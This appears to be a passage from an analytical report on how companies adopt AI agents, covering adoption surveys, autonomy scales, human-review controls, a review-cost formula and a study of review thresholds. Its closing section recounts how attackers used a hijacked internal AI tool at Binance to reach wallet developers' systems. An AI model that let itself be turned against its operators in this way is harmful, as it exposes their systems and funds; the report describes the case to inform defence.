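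Company size explains part of the gap. Suppose every department in the economy has the same 5% chance of trying an agent. A firm with one department then has a 5% chance of being an adopter, while a corporation with 20 departments that decide independently has a chance of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of having an agent somewhere. A survey that draws many respondents from large corporations will therefore report far more adoption than the Census Bureau, which covers many small employers.

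The choice of respondents can raise the figure further. In October, Gartner (2025) reported that 81% of marketing technology leaders were piloting AI agents or had already implemented them. Their job is to buy new software for a department that produces a lot of text. The manufacturer would learn more from even a small survey of accounts payable departments at industrial firms its own size.

In the survey by Ransbotham and colleagues, 10% of respondents agreed that AI systems have decision-making authority now, and 35% expected them to have it in three years. The researchers call this a 250% increase, which is correct for the number of people agreeing. Later they advise companies to prepare because "250% growth is expected in AI decision-making authority", but respondents were estimating whether AI would have authority, not how much. An executive who would let an agent issue $20 refunds and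 one who would let it sign contracts could have given the same answer.

### The claim that 95% of pilots bring no return

*The GenAI Divide*, by Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) at MIT's NANDA project, reported that 95% of organizations were getting "zero return" from generative AI. Between January and June 2025, the team reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI initiatives, interviewed representatives of 52 organizations and surveyed 153 senior leaders at four conferences.

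The 95% figure appears to come from a chart of AI tools built for specific tasks. It shows that 60% of organizations had investigated such a tool, 20% had piloted one and 5% had successfully implemented one. The 95% therefore includes the 80% of organizations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, the failure rate was 75%. General-purpose chatbots did much better, with 50% of organizations having piloted one and 40% having implemented one.

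Even the 75% is based on very few cases. If the percentages refer to the 52 organizations interviewed, 5% is two or three of them. The researchers acknowledge that sample sizes vary by category and that organizations may define success differently. They describe the figures as "directionally accurate" and say they come from individual interviews rather than official company reporting.

Challapally and colleagues counted a tool as successfully implemented if users or executives had said that it caused a marked and sustained effect on productivity or profit, so the chart also didn't measure financial returns. A tool that saved a small company $30,000 a year without anyone remarking on it could fall among the 95%. So could an unfinished pilot that was going well, since large enterprises took nine months or longer to move from a pilot to full implementation.

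Another result in the same report doesn't fit the chart. Tools developed with outside partners reached deployment about 67% of the time, compared with about 33% for tools built internally. The overall rate for these two groups must lie between those figures, but the chart implies 25%. "Deployment" may have been an easier standard than "successfully implemented". If so, the famous figure is the lower of at least two success rates in the report.

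NANDA also had an interest in the diagnosis, because it develops protocols that let AI agents work together. The researchers blame the failures mainly on tools that don't remember or learn, present agentic systems as the remedy, and name NANDA's own protocol as part of the infrastructure these systems need. They also warn that the time to act is short. Fortune's AI editor pointed out this possible incentive in *An MIT report that 95% of AI pilots fail spooked investors* (Kahn, 2025), but saw no indication that NANDA had skewed its results. The diagnosis may still be right. The manufacturer can check it by correcting a supplier's name once and seeing whether the agent makes the same mistake next month.

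### How the numbers change as others repeat them

Fortune reported the 95% figure in three different ways within three days. On August 18, Fortune (2025) reported that about 5% of AI pilot programs achieved "rapid revenue acceleration", while the rest had little or no measurable effect on profit and loss. On August 19, a second article in Fortune (2025) stated that 95% of organizations reported zero impact on profit and loss. On August 21, Kahn wrote that 95% of pilot projects failed to deliver any discernible savings or profits. The articles differed on whether the figure covered pilots or organizations, and on whether it measured fast growth or any gain at all. None of the three descriptions matches the chart. The inconsistency began in NANDA's own summary, which applies the figure to both organizations and pilots.

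The first article and Kahn's also described a larger study than NANDA did. Both mention 150 interviews and a survey of 350 employees, while NANDA's method statement lists 52 organizations and 153 leaders. Virtualization Review (2025) had printed the smaller numbers on August 19. Kahn also wrote that internally built tools succeeded "only one-third as often" as purchased ones, but NANDA's figures were 33% for internally built tools and 67% for purchased ones, or about half as often.

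Investors reacted to the headline. Kahn reports that technology shares fell that week, after the study and remarks by OpenAI's Sam Altman about a bubble in AI startups. Although the title of Kahn's article includes the 95% figure, the article explains that the researchers blamed the way companies used AI more than the technology.

Coverage of Gartner's 40% forecast changed it in similar ways. w.media's *Over 40 percent of Agentic AI projects could face the axe* (2025) called it a "new study", which suggests that someone had studied canceled projects. The Cyprus Mail (2025) attributed the predicted cancellations to costs and unclear business value but left out the third reason, inadequate risk controls, which matters most to a company deciding how much an agent may do alone. The headline of PEX Network's *Gartner* article changed "over 40%" by the end of 2027 to "almost half" by 2028, though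 the text kept the original figure.

Consultancies also repeat one another. *Easy to read, easier to write* (Mackenzie, Radeljić and Heslinga, 2025) reviewed the references in recent consultancy reports on AI in business and policymaking. It credits the reports with speed, easy access and a focus on solutions for clients, but found their evidence often unsatisfactory. Some reports supported their claims by citing clusters of other consultancy reports. Others cited surveys without explaining how they were conducted, or gave poor references or none. A claim without a reference may still be true, since a consultant may know something from client work that no one has published. But when several reports give the same number, they may all have taken it from one source.

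*The Emerging Agentic Enterprise* partly meets this standard. Ransbotham and colleagues disclose the size and timing of their survey and print many of the results in an appendix. But the only outside evidence they cite is a podcast by their own magazine, a newspaper article misdated to 2005, and an Investopedia page on how innovations spread. Their explanation of why agents are spreading so fast relies on the Investopedia page and an executive's account of one company.

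### When analysts warn against hype

Analyst firms also publish warnings about AI agents, which is the simplest objection to treating them as promoters. Gartner's June release described most agent projects as early experiments driven by hype, and advised companies to pursue agents only where they bring clear value. Gartner also told buyers that nearly all agent vendors are pretenders, which is unlikely to have pleased the vendors among its clients. In the October survey, 45% of marketing technology leaders with agents in pilots or production said vendors' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

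Gartner deserves credit for these warnings, which leave a board better off than if it saw only vendors' brochures. They are also compatible with Gartner's business, because a buyer who can't tell the 130 vendors from the thousands has a reason to pay for advice. Even with the warnings, the expected direction is still toward wider use of agents. In its June release, Gartner calls agentic AI a "leap forward" and says that rebuilding workflows around agents is ideal in many cases. Among the marketing technology leaders using or testing agents, 89% still expected significant benefits from their own projects.

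The most practical advice in the June release doesn't rely on figures. Verma suggested using agents for work that requires decisions, conventional automation for routine workflows, and assistants for simple retrieval. At the pump manufacturer, conventional automation could process every invoice that matches its order and delivery record. An agent would handle the exceptions, such as the two missing pumps, and the company would need to decide how much freedom to give the agent only in those cases.

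## How autonomy levels and maturity models set the direction of deployment

Even if the pump manufacturer uses an agent only for invoices that don't match, it must decide whether the agent may settle a difference with a supplier or only draft a question. Advisers often answer with a scale of ordered stages, then place the client on one and describe the next. Some scales rate a single agent, so one company can use several levels at once. A maturity model rates the whole organization and prescribes its next stage.

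Placing people or organizations in a category can imply a judgment about them. Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026) surveyed 20,000 people who use AI at work about their own skills and their employer's support. It put the 19% with strong skills and strong support in a "Frontier" zone, and described the 16% with low skills and little support as "stalled". That word implies that these people and their employers should be moving, whether or not their work would benefit. The report ends with guidance for executives on building a "Frontier Firm".

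### Four scales from advisers and vendors

McKinsey's *The automation curve in agentic commerce* (Mahajan, Mayer and colleagues, 2026) describes shopping on a scale from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, a shopper subscribes to regular deliveries of detergent or coffee. At level 1, an agent compares products and the shopper chooses. At level 2, the agent assembles a basket ready for checkout, and the shopper approves or adjusts it. At level 3, the shopper approves rules instead of purchases, such as ordering groceries if they cost less than $120 and arrive on Friday evening. At level 4, the agent pursues a standing goal, such as keeping household essentials under $300 a month. At level 5, which is still emerging, the shopper's agent negotiates with other agents that handle prices, delivery and payment.

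These levels describe what agents can do, but Mahajan and colleagues expect shoppers to stop at different levels for different purchases. Someone might let an agent buy detergent unattended but only ask it for research on a luxury handbag. They expect autonomy to advance more slowly in business purchasing, because the authority to spend comes from procurement policies, budget owners and risk teams. They call supervised execution, which corresponds to level 3, the "real inflection point" for companies, but don't say how well an agent should perform before a company lets it work at that level.

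Bain's *State of the Art of Agentic AI Transformation* (2025) ranks agents by technical reach. Level 1 agents find information, level 2 agents complete a single task, and level 3 agents run a workflow across several systems. Level 4 is a loose network of cooperating agents, which Bain described as still "on the whiteboard". The levels don't specify who approves an action.

Bain's evidence comes from the lower levels of its scale. It reports that leading companies used information retrieval and single-task AI to raise EBITDA, a common measure of operating profit, by 10% to 25%. It expects further gains from agents but warns that errors compound over many steps. If an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will complete a ten-step job correctly only about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). Success at level 1 is therefore weak evidence that the same company will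 succeed at level 3.

In the August 2025 release that predicted agents in 40% of enterprise applications, Gartner also set out five stages, each with a date. Most applications will have assistants by the end of 2025, and many will have task-specific agents by 2026. Agents will work together within one application by 2027 and across applications by 2028. By 2029, at least half of knowledge workers will learn to work with, govern or create agents. Only this last stage describes what employees can do rather than what the software does. As is normal for a forecast, no stage has to succeed before the next begins, but a buyer who treats the forecast as a plan has no test of whether one step has worked before the date of the next.

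Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025) describes three phases of becoming a Frontier Firm, a company organized around teams of people and agents. First, an assistant helps employees with their existing work. Next, agents take on specific tasks at human direction. Finally, agents run entire processes while people set the direction and check in as needed. Microsoft expected every organization to be on this journey within two to five years. It also said that the journey is "not a strictly linear progression" and that an organization can be in all three phases at once.

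Microsoft's report makes becoming a Frontier Firm look attractive. Among leaders at these firms, 71% said their company was thriving, compared with 39% of workers worldwide. But this comparison can't show that moving through the phases helps a company thrive. Leaders may be more optimistic than workers at any company, and Microsoft identified the 844 leaders at Frontier Firms partly by their belief that agents are key to earning a return on AI.

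Microsoft's how-to guide *Becoming a Frontier Firm* contains the most practical test in any of the four scales. It suggests running a new agent in parallel with employees. Only the employees' decisions take effect, and the company checks whether the agent's would have been right. The guide then advises increasing autonomy gradually "as trust grows", but it sets no pass mark or length for the trial. The length matters because an agent that makes no mistakes on 300 invoices could still have a true error rate of about 1%, or 200 bad payments a year at a company with 20,000 invoices.

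Many of the guide's success measures count usage. First-phase measures include the share of a team that habitually uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Second-phase measures include the number of agents used per person, alongside better measures such as improvement against a department's own performance targets. A finance department could raise its number of agents per person by splitting one invoice agent into two.

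| Scale | What changes at each step | What the person does | Evidence required to move up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues, McKinsey | 0: repeat orders; 1: comparison; 2: ready basket; 3: purchases within rules; 4: standing goals; 5: agents deal with agents | 0: sets up the order; 1: chooses; 2: approves the basket; 3: sets rules and handles exceptions; 4: steps in occasionally; 5: not specified | None set, though they expect trust to grow with reliable performance |
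| Bain | 1: finds information; 2: completes one task; 3: works across systems; 4: joins a network of agents | Not defined by level | None set, though Bain stresses redesigning processes and cleaning up data |
| Gartner | 1: assistants; 2: task-specific agents; 3: agents cooperate in one application; 4: agents cooperate across applications; 5: workers create agents | 1: directs the assistant; 2 and 3: not specified; 4: pursues goals without opening each application; 5: works with, governs or creates agents | None; each stage has a date |
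| Microsoft | 1: assistants; 2: agents take on tasks; 3: agents run processes | 1: does the work with help; 2: directs agents and signs off at set points; 3: sets direction and reviews exceptions | Testing and a parallel run, with no pass mark |

### Scales for design and risk assessment

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang name five levels of autonomy after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the work with the agent and can take over at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant who gives advice and feedback but can't take over. At level 4, the user is an approver who only removes obstacles and signs off on consequential actions. At level 5, the user is an observer who can monitor the agent and switch it off in an emergency, but has no other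 control.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat the level as a choice the designer makes for a given use, and write that "more autonomy does not simply mean a better agent". They recommend level 1 for high-stakes expert work and think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. Researchers can also use the levels to sort products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included only products at level 2 or above in its catalog of 30 agents.

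Feng, McDonald and Zhang propose certificates that state the maximum level of autonomy at which an agent operates. A developer would give the agent to an outside body and argue that it operates no higher than, say, level 3. The body would test this claim and certify level 3 as the maximum. The developer would have to renew the certificate if it changed the model or gave the agent new tools.

To find the right level, testers would first let the agent work alone, then add human help until it reached a chosen success rate. Suppose the manufacturer wants an agent to handle 99% of 500 old invoices correctly. The agent gets 470 (94%) right alone and 496 (99.2%) right when a clerk can reject its payments. The agent would rate level 4, with the clerk as approver. This gives the manufacturer a test that an agent can fail. But a success rate counts a €50 error and a €50,000 error equally. The method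 also makes the level depend on how capable the agent is, although the researchers otherwise argue for keeping autonomy and capability separate.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), draws on this work to guide organizations that deploy agents. It describes four degrees of human involvement. A person can approve every step, approve significant steps such as payments, approve only critical steps such as payments above a set amount, or observe.

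IMDA also separates autonomy from what it calls the action-space, the range of actions an agent may take. An agent that plans its own work but can only read supplier records may do less damage than a closely scripted one with access to the bank account. In its risk assessment, IMDA treats greater autonomy as a factor that makes errors more likely, because the agent becomes less predictable. An organization that gives its agents more autonomy therefore has an added risk to justify. However, IMDA doesn't oppose greater autonomy, and it warns that continuous human oversight of every workflow becomes impractical at scale.

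IMDA updated the framework with case studies and new best practices in May 2026, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). Consultancies had already influenced the January version toward tighter limits on agents. IMDA cites PwC when it recommends giving agents only the access they need, McKinsey on isolating risky tasks, and BCG on how one agent's flawed behavior can spread to others.

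### One invoice agent on six scales

The scales differ most clearly in how they rate the same agent under different approval rules. Suppose the manufacturer's agent reads supplier emails, checks the ERP and warehouse systems, and prepares payments. The company could have a clerk approve every payment, let the agent make payments of up to €5,000 without approval, or let it make all payments and have an auditor check them afterward.

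| Scale | Clerk approves every payment | Agent pays up to €5,000 alone | Agent pays everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahajan and colleagues, McKinsey | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 3 or 4 |
| Bain | Level 3 | Level 3 | Level 3 |
| Gartner | Stage 1 or 2 | Stage 2 | Stage 2 |
| Microsoft | Phase 2 | Phase 2 or 3 | Phase 3 |
| *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* | Level 2, 3 or 4 | Level 4 | Level 4 or 5 |
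| IMDA | Second of four | Third of four | Fourth of four |

On Bain's scale, the company could remove every approval and remain at level 3, because the agent would still work across the same systems. If it split the agent into several that cooperate, it would move closer to Bain's level 4 and Gartner's stage 3, even if a clerk still approved every payment. A company can therefore move up a level on these two scales by changing its software without changing its oversight. A board that mistakes the levels for degrees of autonomy might remove approvals to reach the next level, even though that level doesn't require it.

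The boundary between the second and third phases in Microsoft's guide is unclear. A second-phase example brings in a person for transactions above $10,000. An example from the third phase, which is supposed to be more autonomous, lets AI approve expenses only up to $5,000. An $8,000 transaction could therefore go through without a person in phase 2 but need a manager in phase 3. The examples are illustrations and may refer to different kinds of spending, but they don't help the manufacturer decide which phase its €5,000 limit belongs to.

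On the user-role scale, the level depends on how the clerk works. A clerk who edits the agent's drafts and writes some of the supplier queries is a collaborator (level 2), while one who only signs off is an approver (level 4). The term "human in the loop" covers both. IMDA's scale is the easiest to apply here because its example is payments.

### Do ladders favor more autonomy?

Critics of these scales can argue that numbering the stages makes more autonomy look like progress whatever the task. Some of the wording supports them. In its guide, Microsoft names the phases Foundation, Expansion and Frontier, and tells companies in the last one to "push the automation ambition". Gartner's warning to software companies about falling behind adds to the pressure. Bain writes that "every day a company waits is another day it's left behind", but it is referring to cleaning up processes, data and applications,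 which would help the manufacturer at any level.

The four scales also offer little guidance on moving down. Mahajan and colleagues mention "reversible authority" for companies' agents, but none of the four advisers specifies what result should lead a client to take authority back.

Other passages contradict the criticism. Mahajan and colleagues call their model "a curve rather than a ladder" and write that "the goal is not maximum autonomy but optimal delegation". Bain expects human-in-the-loop applications to remain the practical choice for years and recommends "Iron Man suits, not fully autonomous Iron Man robots". Even Microsoft tells companies in its guide to identify which decisions "will always require human sign-off". Gartner's August release has no comparable advice, though two months earlier the firm had recommended agents only for some kinds of work.

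Microsoft's *How Frontier Firms are rebuilding the operating model* (2026) describes four patterns of work. An author calls on AI for help, an editor approves its drafts, a director hands over whole tasks, and an orchestrator designs a system of agents and deals with exceptions. Microsoft now tells leaders more explicitly to match each kind of work to a suitable pattern and not to aim for the fourth everywhere. Under this advice, the manufacturer's clerk could remain an editor indefinitely, and the company would not have failed. The same post promotes Copilot Cowork, a product for delegating multistep work, so Microsoft still benefits if customers move some tasks to patterns that delegate more to AI.

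Such qualifications can weaken when others reuse a scale. Bain presented its levels as a progression in what the technology can do. *Agentic AI Framework* (2026), an unsigned synthesis of six industry reports, calls them a "maturity model" and tells executives to assess which level their organization has reached. It keeps Bain's advice about human-in-the-loop systems, but where Bain warned that companies that fall behind may struggle to catch up, the synthesis warns of falling "permanently behind".

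The criticism therefore applies better to the format than to the advice as a whole. A finance chief who copies the stages onto a slide will probably leave out the paragraph about optimal delegation, and the stages alone give the board no reason to stop at level 2. They could also slow down an impatient board, since they imply that an organization shouldn't start at the top level. The synthesis that warns of falling permanently behind also advises against jumping directly to networks of agents.

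More autonomy will often be the right choice, especially as models improve. If the invoice agent has matched the clerks' decisions through a long parallel run, requiring a signature for every €40 invoice wastes their time. None of the four advisers reports what clients did after adopting its scale, so it isn't known whether the scales lead companies to grant more autonomy or whether companies that already want more autonomy choose a scale to explain it.

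The manufacturer can still benefit from a scale by setting its own conditions for moving up or down. For example, it might raise the automatic limit to €5,000 after 1,000 parallel invoices without a wrong payment. Whenever the vendor changes the model, the manufacturer would return the limit to zero until the agent passes the same test again.

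## Advice on human review and risk controls, and evidence on whether they work

A payment limit determines which invoices the agent may pay on its own. The pump manufacturer still has to decide who checks the others, what the agent must never do, what records to keep and who can shut the agent down. Control frameworks are supposed to help with these decisions. Those that consultancies write for all kinds of companies include most of the right questions but leave the client to answer many of them.

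### What the frameworks tell a client to build

Four of the five principles behind McKinsey's "agentic AI mesh", its architecture for governing agents, are about engineering. Under these, a company should be able to add any agent or model without reworking the system, split tasks among cooperating agents, keep functions such as memory and logic separate, and replace any vendor's component. The fifth, "governed autonomy", is about controlling agents through policies, permissions and escalation rules inside the system.

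McKinsey also tells companies to sort agents by function, for example into task automators and virtual collaborators, and to choose an oversight model for each group, but it doesn't say what those models should contain. It asks when an agent should act and when it should defer, but says only that clarity will take time and experimentation. It also asks who decides which agents a company builds or retires, and partly answers by proposing a council of business leaders and the heads of personnel, data and IT. The manufacturer would learn that its invoice agent needs a limit and an escalation rule, but would have to work out both itself.

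McKinsey's *Deploying agentic AI with safety and security* gives more concrete advice. It compares agents to "digital insiders" who can do harm by mistake or because an attacker has taken control of them. In one example, an agent that processes credit data records a short-term debt as income. Another agent uses that figure to produce a credit score, and a third approves the loan. A person who checked only the final approval would see a good score and might not notice the error.

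McKinsey mostly recommends keeping records and controlling access. It advises companies to keep an inventory of their agents that lists each one's model, data sources, permissions and owner, and to log each agent's prompts, decisions, intermediate reasoning, outputs and actions. Before launch, it says, companies should rehearse the worst cases, such as an agent that stops responding or turns malicious, and prepare a way to terminate the agent and carry on without it. McKinsey doesn't say who may terminate it. If an invoice agent starts paying duplicates on a Saturday night, the clerk on call needs to know whether they can switch it off without the finance chief's approval.

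In its 2026 advice, Deloitte focuses more on the reviewers. It tells companies to map how work actually gets done, find the points where a person must be accountable, and make those checkpoints hard to bypass. It recommends "purposeful friction" instead of a final approval step, so that a person is brought in for exceptions, real ambiguity and consequential trade-offs. It also warns that reviewers can end up approving work without scrutiny once approval speed is the main performance measure. Deloitte drew on executive interviews, its own surveys and four imagined futures. It did not compare companies with and without this friction.

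| | McKinsey's mesh | McKinsey's safety guidance | Deloitte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves what | An oversight model for each type of agent, not specified | A responsible owner and a human in the loop; no list of actions or amounts | People, at points that require judgment; no roles or amounts |
| What the agent can't do | Anything outside its policies and permissions | Reach data or networks outside its contained environment | Skip an accountability checkpoint |
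| What the company records | Agent behavior, for monitoring and audit | Actions, prompts, decisions, reasoning and outputs | Error rates and quality, alongside speed and adoption |
| Who can stop the agent | Not specified | A termination mechanism, but no named person | Not specified |

Microsoft gives clearer answers for its Payables Agent. A person must approve each invoice before the agent can post it, and an administrator can switch the agent off. Microsoft's deployment guide for Frontier Firms covers all kinds of agents and is less specific. For example, it doesn't give a pass mark for a trial. Some vagueness is unavoidable, because an adviser can't set a company's payment limit without seeing its invoices. But neither McKinsey nor Deloitte explains how to calculate a limit, which an adviser could do.

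Other advisers want to move away from routine approvals. *Autonomy requires trust in AI*, a report by the analyst firm HFS Research and the services company Genpact, praises companies that decide in advance where an agent may act, when it must escalate and what evidence it must keep. These companies build controls into their operations instead of asking people to approve every action. That may well be better than having people rush through large numbers of approvals, but HFS doesn't report whether these companies made fewer errors, and Genpact sells services of this kind. Of the 545 executives surveyed for the report, 32% said a lack of mature testing methods made it hard to trust agents to act alone.

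Practitioners seem to want control over agentic AI more than they want to consult the people it affects. Ackerman (2025), in *Perceptions of Agentic AI in Organizations*, surveyed 44 professionals who work with large North American organizations. The respondents asked for guardrails, fail-safes and kill switches. Among the coded answers about autonomy and control, 22 also concerned transparency and 20 concerned accountability, but only two concerned engaging the people affected. The sample is small, and about 60% of it came from the technology industry. Leaving out the people affected could still be costly in invoice processing, because suppliers and clerks are usually the first to notice a wrong payment.

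### Whether reviewers catch the errors

All this advice relies on people noticing when the machine is wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only about 20% when it was wrong. The accuracy of very experienced radiologists fell less, from about 82% to about 46%.

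Researchers call this automation bias. A clerk who has to approve 200 drafts before lunch could easily show it too, although an invoice for twelve pumps and a delivery record for ten are easier to compare than two readings of a mammogram.

Gaole He, Gianluca Demartini and Ujwal Gadiraju tested human oversight of AI agents in a 2025 study in which 248 people worked with an agent on simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a plan and then carried it out step by step, and the researchers varied how much people took part at each stage. People and the agent worked well together when the plan was good and people stepped in during execution where necessary. But people easily misjudged whether to trust a plan that merely sounded plausible. For the same reason, a reviewer might approve a wrong payment if an invoice agent attaches a fluent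 explanation to it.

Some experimental evidence supports adding friction, as Deloitte suggests. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos found in 2021 that people relied less on incorrect AI suggestions when the software made them think first, for example by committing to an answer before they saw the AI's. Explaining the AI's suggestion worked less well. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance the most. If the manufacturer let its clerks choose the approval screen they liked best, they might choose the one with which they catch the fewest errors.

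Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argued in 2022 that requiring human oversight can do harm. Green reviewed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found that the policies assume people can do this well, when they mostly can't. An agency can adopt a flawed algorithm, point to the person who reviews its decisions, and leave the flaws in place. The reviewer makes the system look legitimate, and the agency and its vendor can avoid responsibility for the harm. Green proposes that an agency first justify using the algorithm at all and show that the proposed oversight works, then submit both the justification and the evidence to public review.

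A private company doesn't need public approval for its invoice software, but it can still ask for evidence that human review works. McKinsey's safety guidance calls the agentic workforce "inevitable", and its questions for technology leaders cover policies, skills, permissions and logs, but not how often human reviewers catch mistakes. On the firm's podcast, partner Rich Isenberg described agency as "a transfer of decision rights" and asked who is accountable when the system acts. That is a good question for a board, but naming an accountable person prevents wrong payments only if that person has the time and authority to stop them.

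Green's argument doesn't show that human review is useless or that an agent is safe without it. A clerk who catches half the errors may save a company far more than the clerk's time costs, and the company can partly check this by calculating both amounts.

### What review costs and what it saves

The expected cost of a review policy is the cost of the reviews plus the losses from the errors that get through:

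Cost = N·r·k + L·N·e·(1 − s·c)

N is the number of decisions, r is the share that a person reviews, and k is the cost of one review. The agent's error rate is e, and L is the average loss from a missed error. A share s of all errors falls within the reviewed decisions, and the reviewer catches a share c of those.

Suppose the agent handles 10,000 invoices and gets 200 of them (2%) wrong. Reviewing an invoice costs $2, and clerks catch 70% of the errors in the invoices they review. The manufacturer could review none of the invoices, all of them, or only the 10% that the software flags as doubtful. Assume the flagged invoices contain 60% of the errors.

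| | Errors missed | Cost if L = $100 | Cost if L = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 200 | $20,000 | $200,000 |
| Full review | 60 | $26,000 | $80,000 |
| Review of the flagged 10% | 116 | $13,600 | $118,000 |

If an error costs $100, reviewing everything is the most expensive choice and flagged review is the cheapest. Full review becomes the cheapest when an error costs more than about $321, as it would at $1,000. Below about $24, even flagged review costs more than it saves. Two advisers with the same product and test results could therefore recommend opposite designs because they assumed different losses.

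The catch rate matters almost as much. If it fell from 70% to 20%, roughly the inexperienced radiologists' accuracy on wrong suggestions, full review at L = $1,000 would require ten times as many reviews as flagged review and cost $2,000 more in total ($180,000 versus $178,000). Better agents also weaken the case for full review. If the error rate fell to 0.5% and the other figures stayed at their original values, full review would be cheapest only when an average error cost more than about $1,290.

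The manufacturer should ask who supplied L. A vendor whose business case counts the clerks' hours saved but assigns no cost to errors has in effect set L to zero. A consultancy that sells control projects has an incentive to set it high. The finance department can estimate L itself from past duplicate payments, late fees, money it never recovered and staff time spent on corrections. If it has no such records, it can at least calculate the value of L at which its preferred design stops being the cheapest, and ask whether the real value is likely to be higher.

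Using the average cost of an error can also obscure a single very large one. Suppose 199 of the 200 errors cost $50 each and one costs $50,000. The average is about $300, at which flagged review costs about $36,800 and full review about $38,000. Now suppose the company reviews only payments above $10,000, and there are 200 of these, including the one with the large error. The reviews cost $400, and the total expected cost is about $25,350, even though the clerks would miss every small error. In this example, a simple payment limit works better than a flag that is good at finding errors but ignores their size.

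The formula leaves out the cost of delay and the correct payments that reviewers reject. It also uses a fixed catch rate, although a clerk who sees 20 doubtful invoices a day may read them more carefully than one who sees 200. The manufacturer can measure the rate by adding known errors to the queue and counting how many the clerks find.

### Choosing a review policy and testing it on new cases

The assumption that 10% of invoices hold 60% of the errors also needs a test. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, September 2026) describes a method, called READY, for choosing a review policy and then checking it on cases that weren't used to choose it. Most of its authors work at Scale AI, which sells data and evaluations to AI developers.

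Their example is an audit of hospital records. An agent receives a patient's file and a question, such as whether the patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It returns one of four verdicts, two of which are different ways of saying that the record doesn't settle the question. It also states how confident it is, as a percentage. The policy accepts verdicts at or above a chosen confidence and sends the rest to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then:

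R = (1 − r)·a + r·h

Here r is again the share of cases a person reviews, a is the agent's success rate on verdicts accepted without review, and h is the success rate on reviewed cases.

The researchers ran 16 AI systems on 750 cases and split the cases randomly in half. On one half, they looked for the confidence threshold that required the least review while reaching 81% reliability, which was the 76% target plus a safety margin of five percentage points. They froze that threshold and applied it to the other 375 cases. A policy qualified only if the lower end of a 95% confidence estimate of its reliability was at least 76%. Across all the targets they tried, 95% of policies qualified with the safety margin and only 46% without it.

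| System | Accuracy without review | Share reviewed | Reliability with review | Lower bound | Weakest reviewer that would suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | 67.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 69.9% | 41.6% | 79.6% | 76.4% | 89.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | None |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | 76.0% |

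Accuracy alone would not have shown a buyer how well each model worked with human review. Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more review because its stated confidence was a poorer guide to which of its verdicts were wrong. GLM-5.2 was more accurate than either and appeared to need little review, but it failed because its result on the new cases was too close to the target to be convincing. Gemini-3.1-Pro gave only five different confidence values, so the only threshold that worked sent every case to a clinician.

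The results also suggest that the invoice example overstates how well a flag catches errors. If Sonnet 5 was equally accurate on both halves, the 29.6% of cases it sent to review contained roughly 58% of its errors. A flag like that would raise the manufacturer's cost at L = $100 from $13,600 to about $17,800, which is still less than the cost of no review. Clinical records differ from invoices, though, and a mismatch with the purchase order may be a better warning than an agent's own confidence.

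The main weakness is that no clinicians reviewed the escalated cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would succeed 90% of the time. The last column in the table shows how much each policy depends on this assumption. Sonnet 5's policy would still qualify if reviewers succeeded about 68% of the time, but GPT-5.6-Luna's would need them to succeed 89% of the time. The researchers acknowledge that escalated cases may be harder than average. Reviewers who had seen the agent's verdict might also defer to it, as the radiologists did.

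The target is also low, since few finance departments would accept 76% reliability. Raising it to 85% would have sent more than 90% of these systems' cases to a person. Newer models may do much better, but any material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires a new test.

The manufacturer could copy the procedure with 1,000 old invoices whose correct treatment it knows. It would use 500 to choose the limits and the other 500 to test them, and have clerks review the escalated ones. Saved records are enough if clerks review the work after the agent has finished, but if a clerk can correct the agent halfway through, the company has to run the agent again under each policy, because the correction changes what the agent does next.

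Logs help with such tests, but a record of what the agent did is more useful than its explanation of why. When a requirement concerns how the agent worked, Chatrath and colleagues accept only observable evidence, such as retrieved documents and tool calls. They cite research showing that a model's plausible explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer. The same caution applies to the reasoning logs that McKinsey recommends.

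### The hijacked AI tool at Binance

The cost formula and READY both deal with an agent's ordinary mistakes, but an attacker looks for the action that does the most damage. In October 2026 thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and one of the company's internal AI tools helped them reach its systems.

Constantin (2026), in *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack*, summarizes Binance's incident report. In June an engineer on the wallet team downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance found the infection and replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned whom the engineer worked with. In September they approached another engineer, who was looking for a new job, and after several rounds of fake interviews sent a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and the internal AI tool to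 take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that authorizes wallet transactions. They emptied five wallets of 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP within four minutes, then moved on to other currencies.

Most of the attack was conventional, and the AI tool did not move the money itself. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, the security executive Ori Segal said that none of the other elements, which included reused credentials and an overly broad deployment permission, required an AI model. Segal thought the attackers' ability to use the victim's own AI tool was new. Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity in video calls, so Segal isn't a neutral observer, but the point about permissions doesn't help sell that product.

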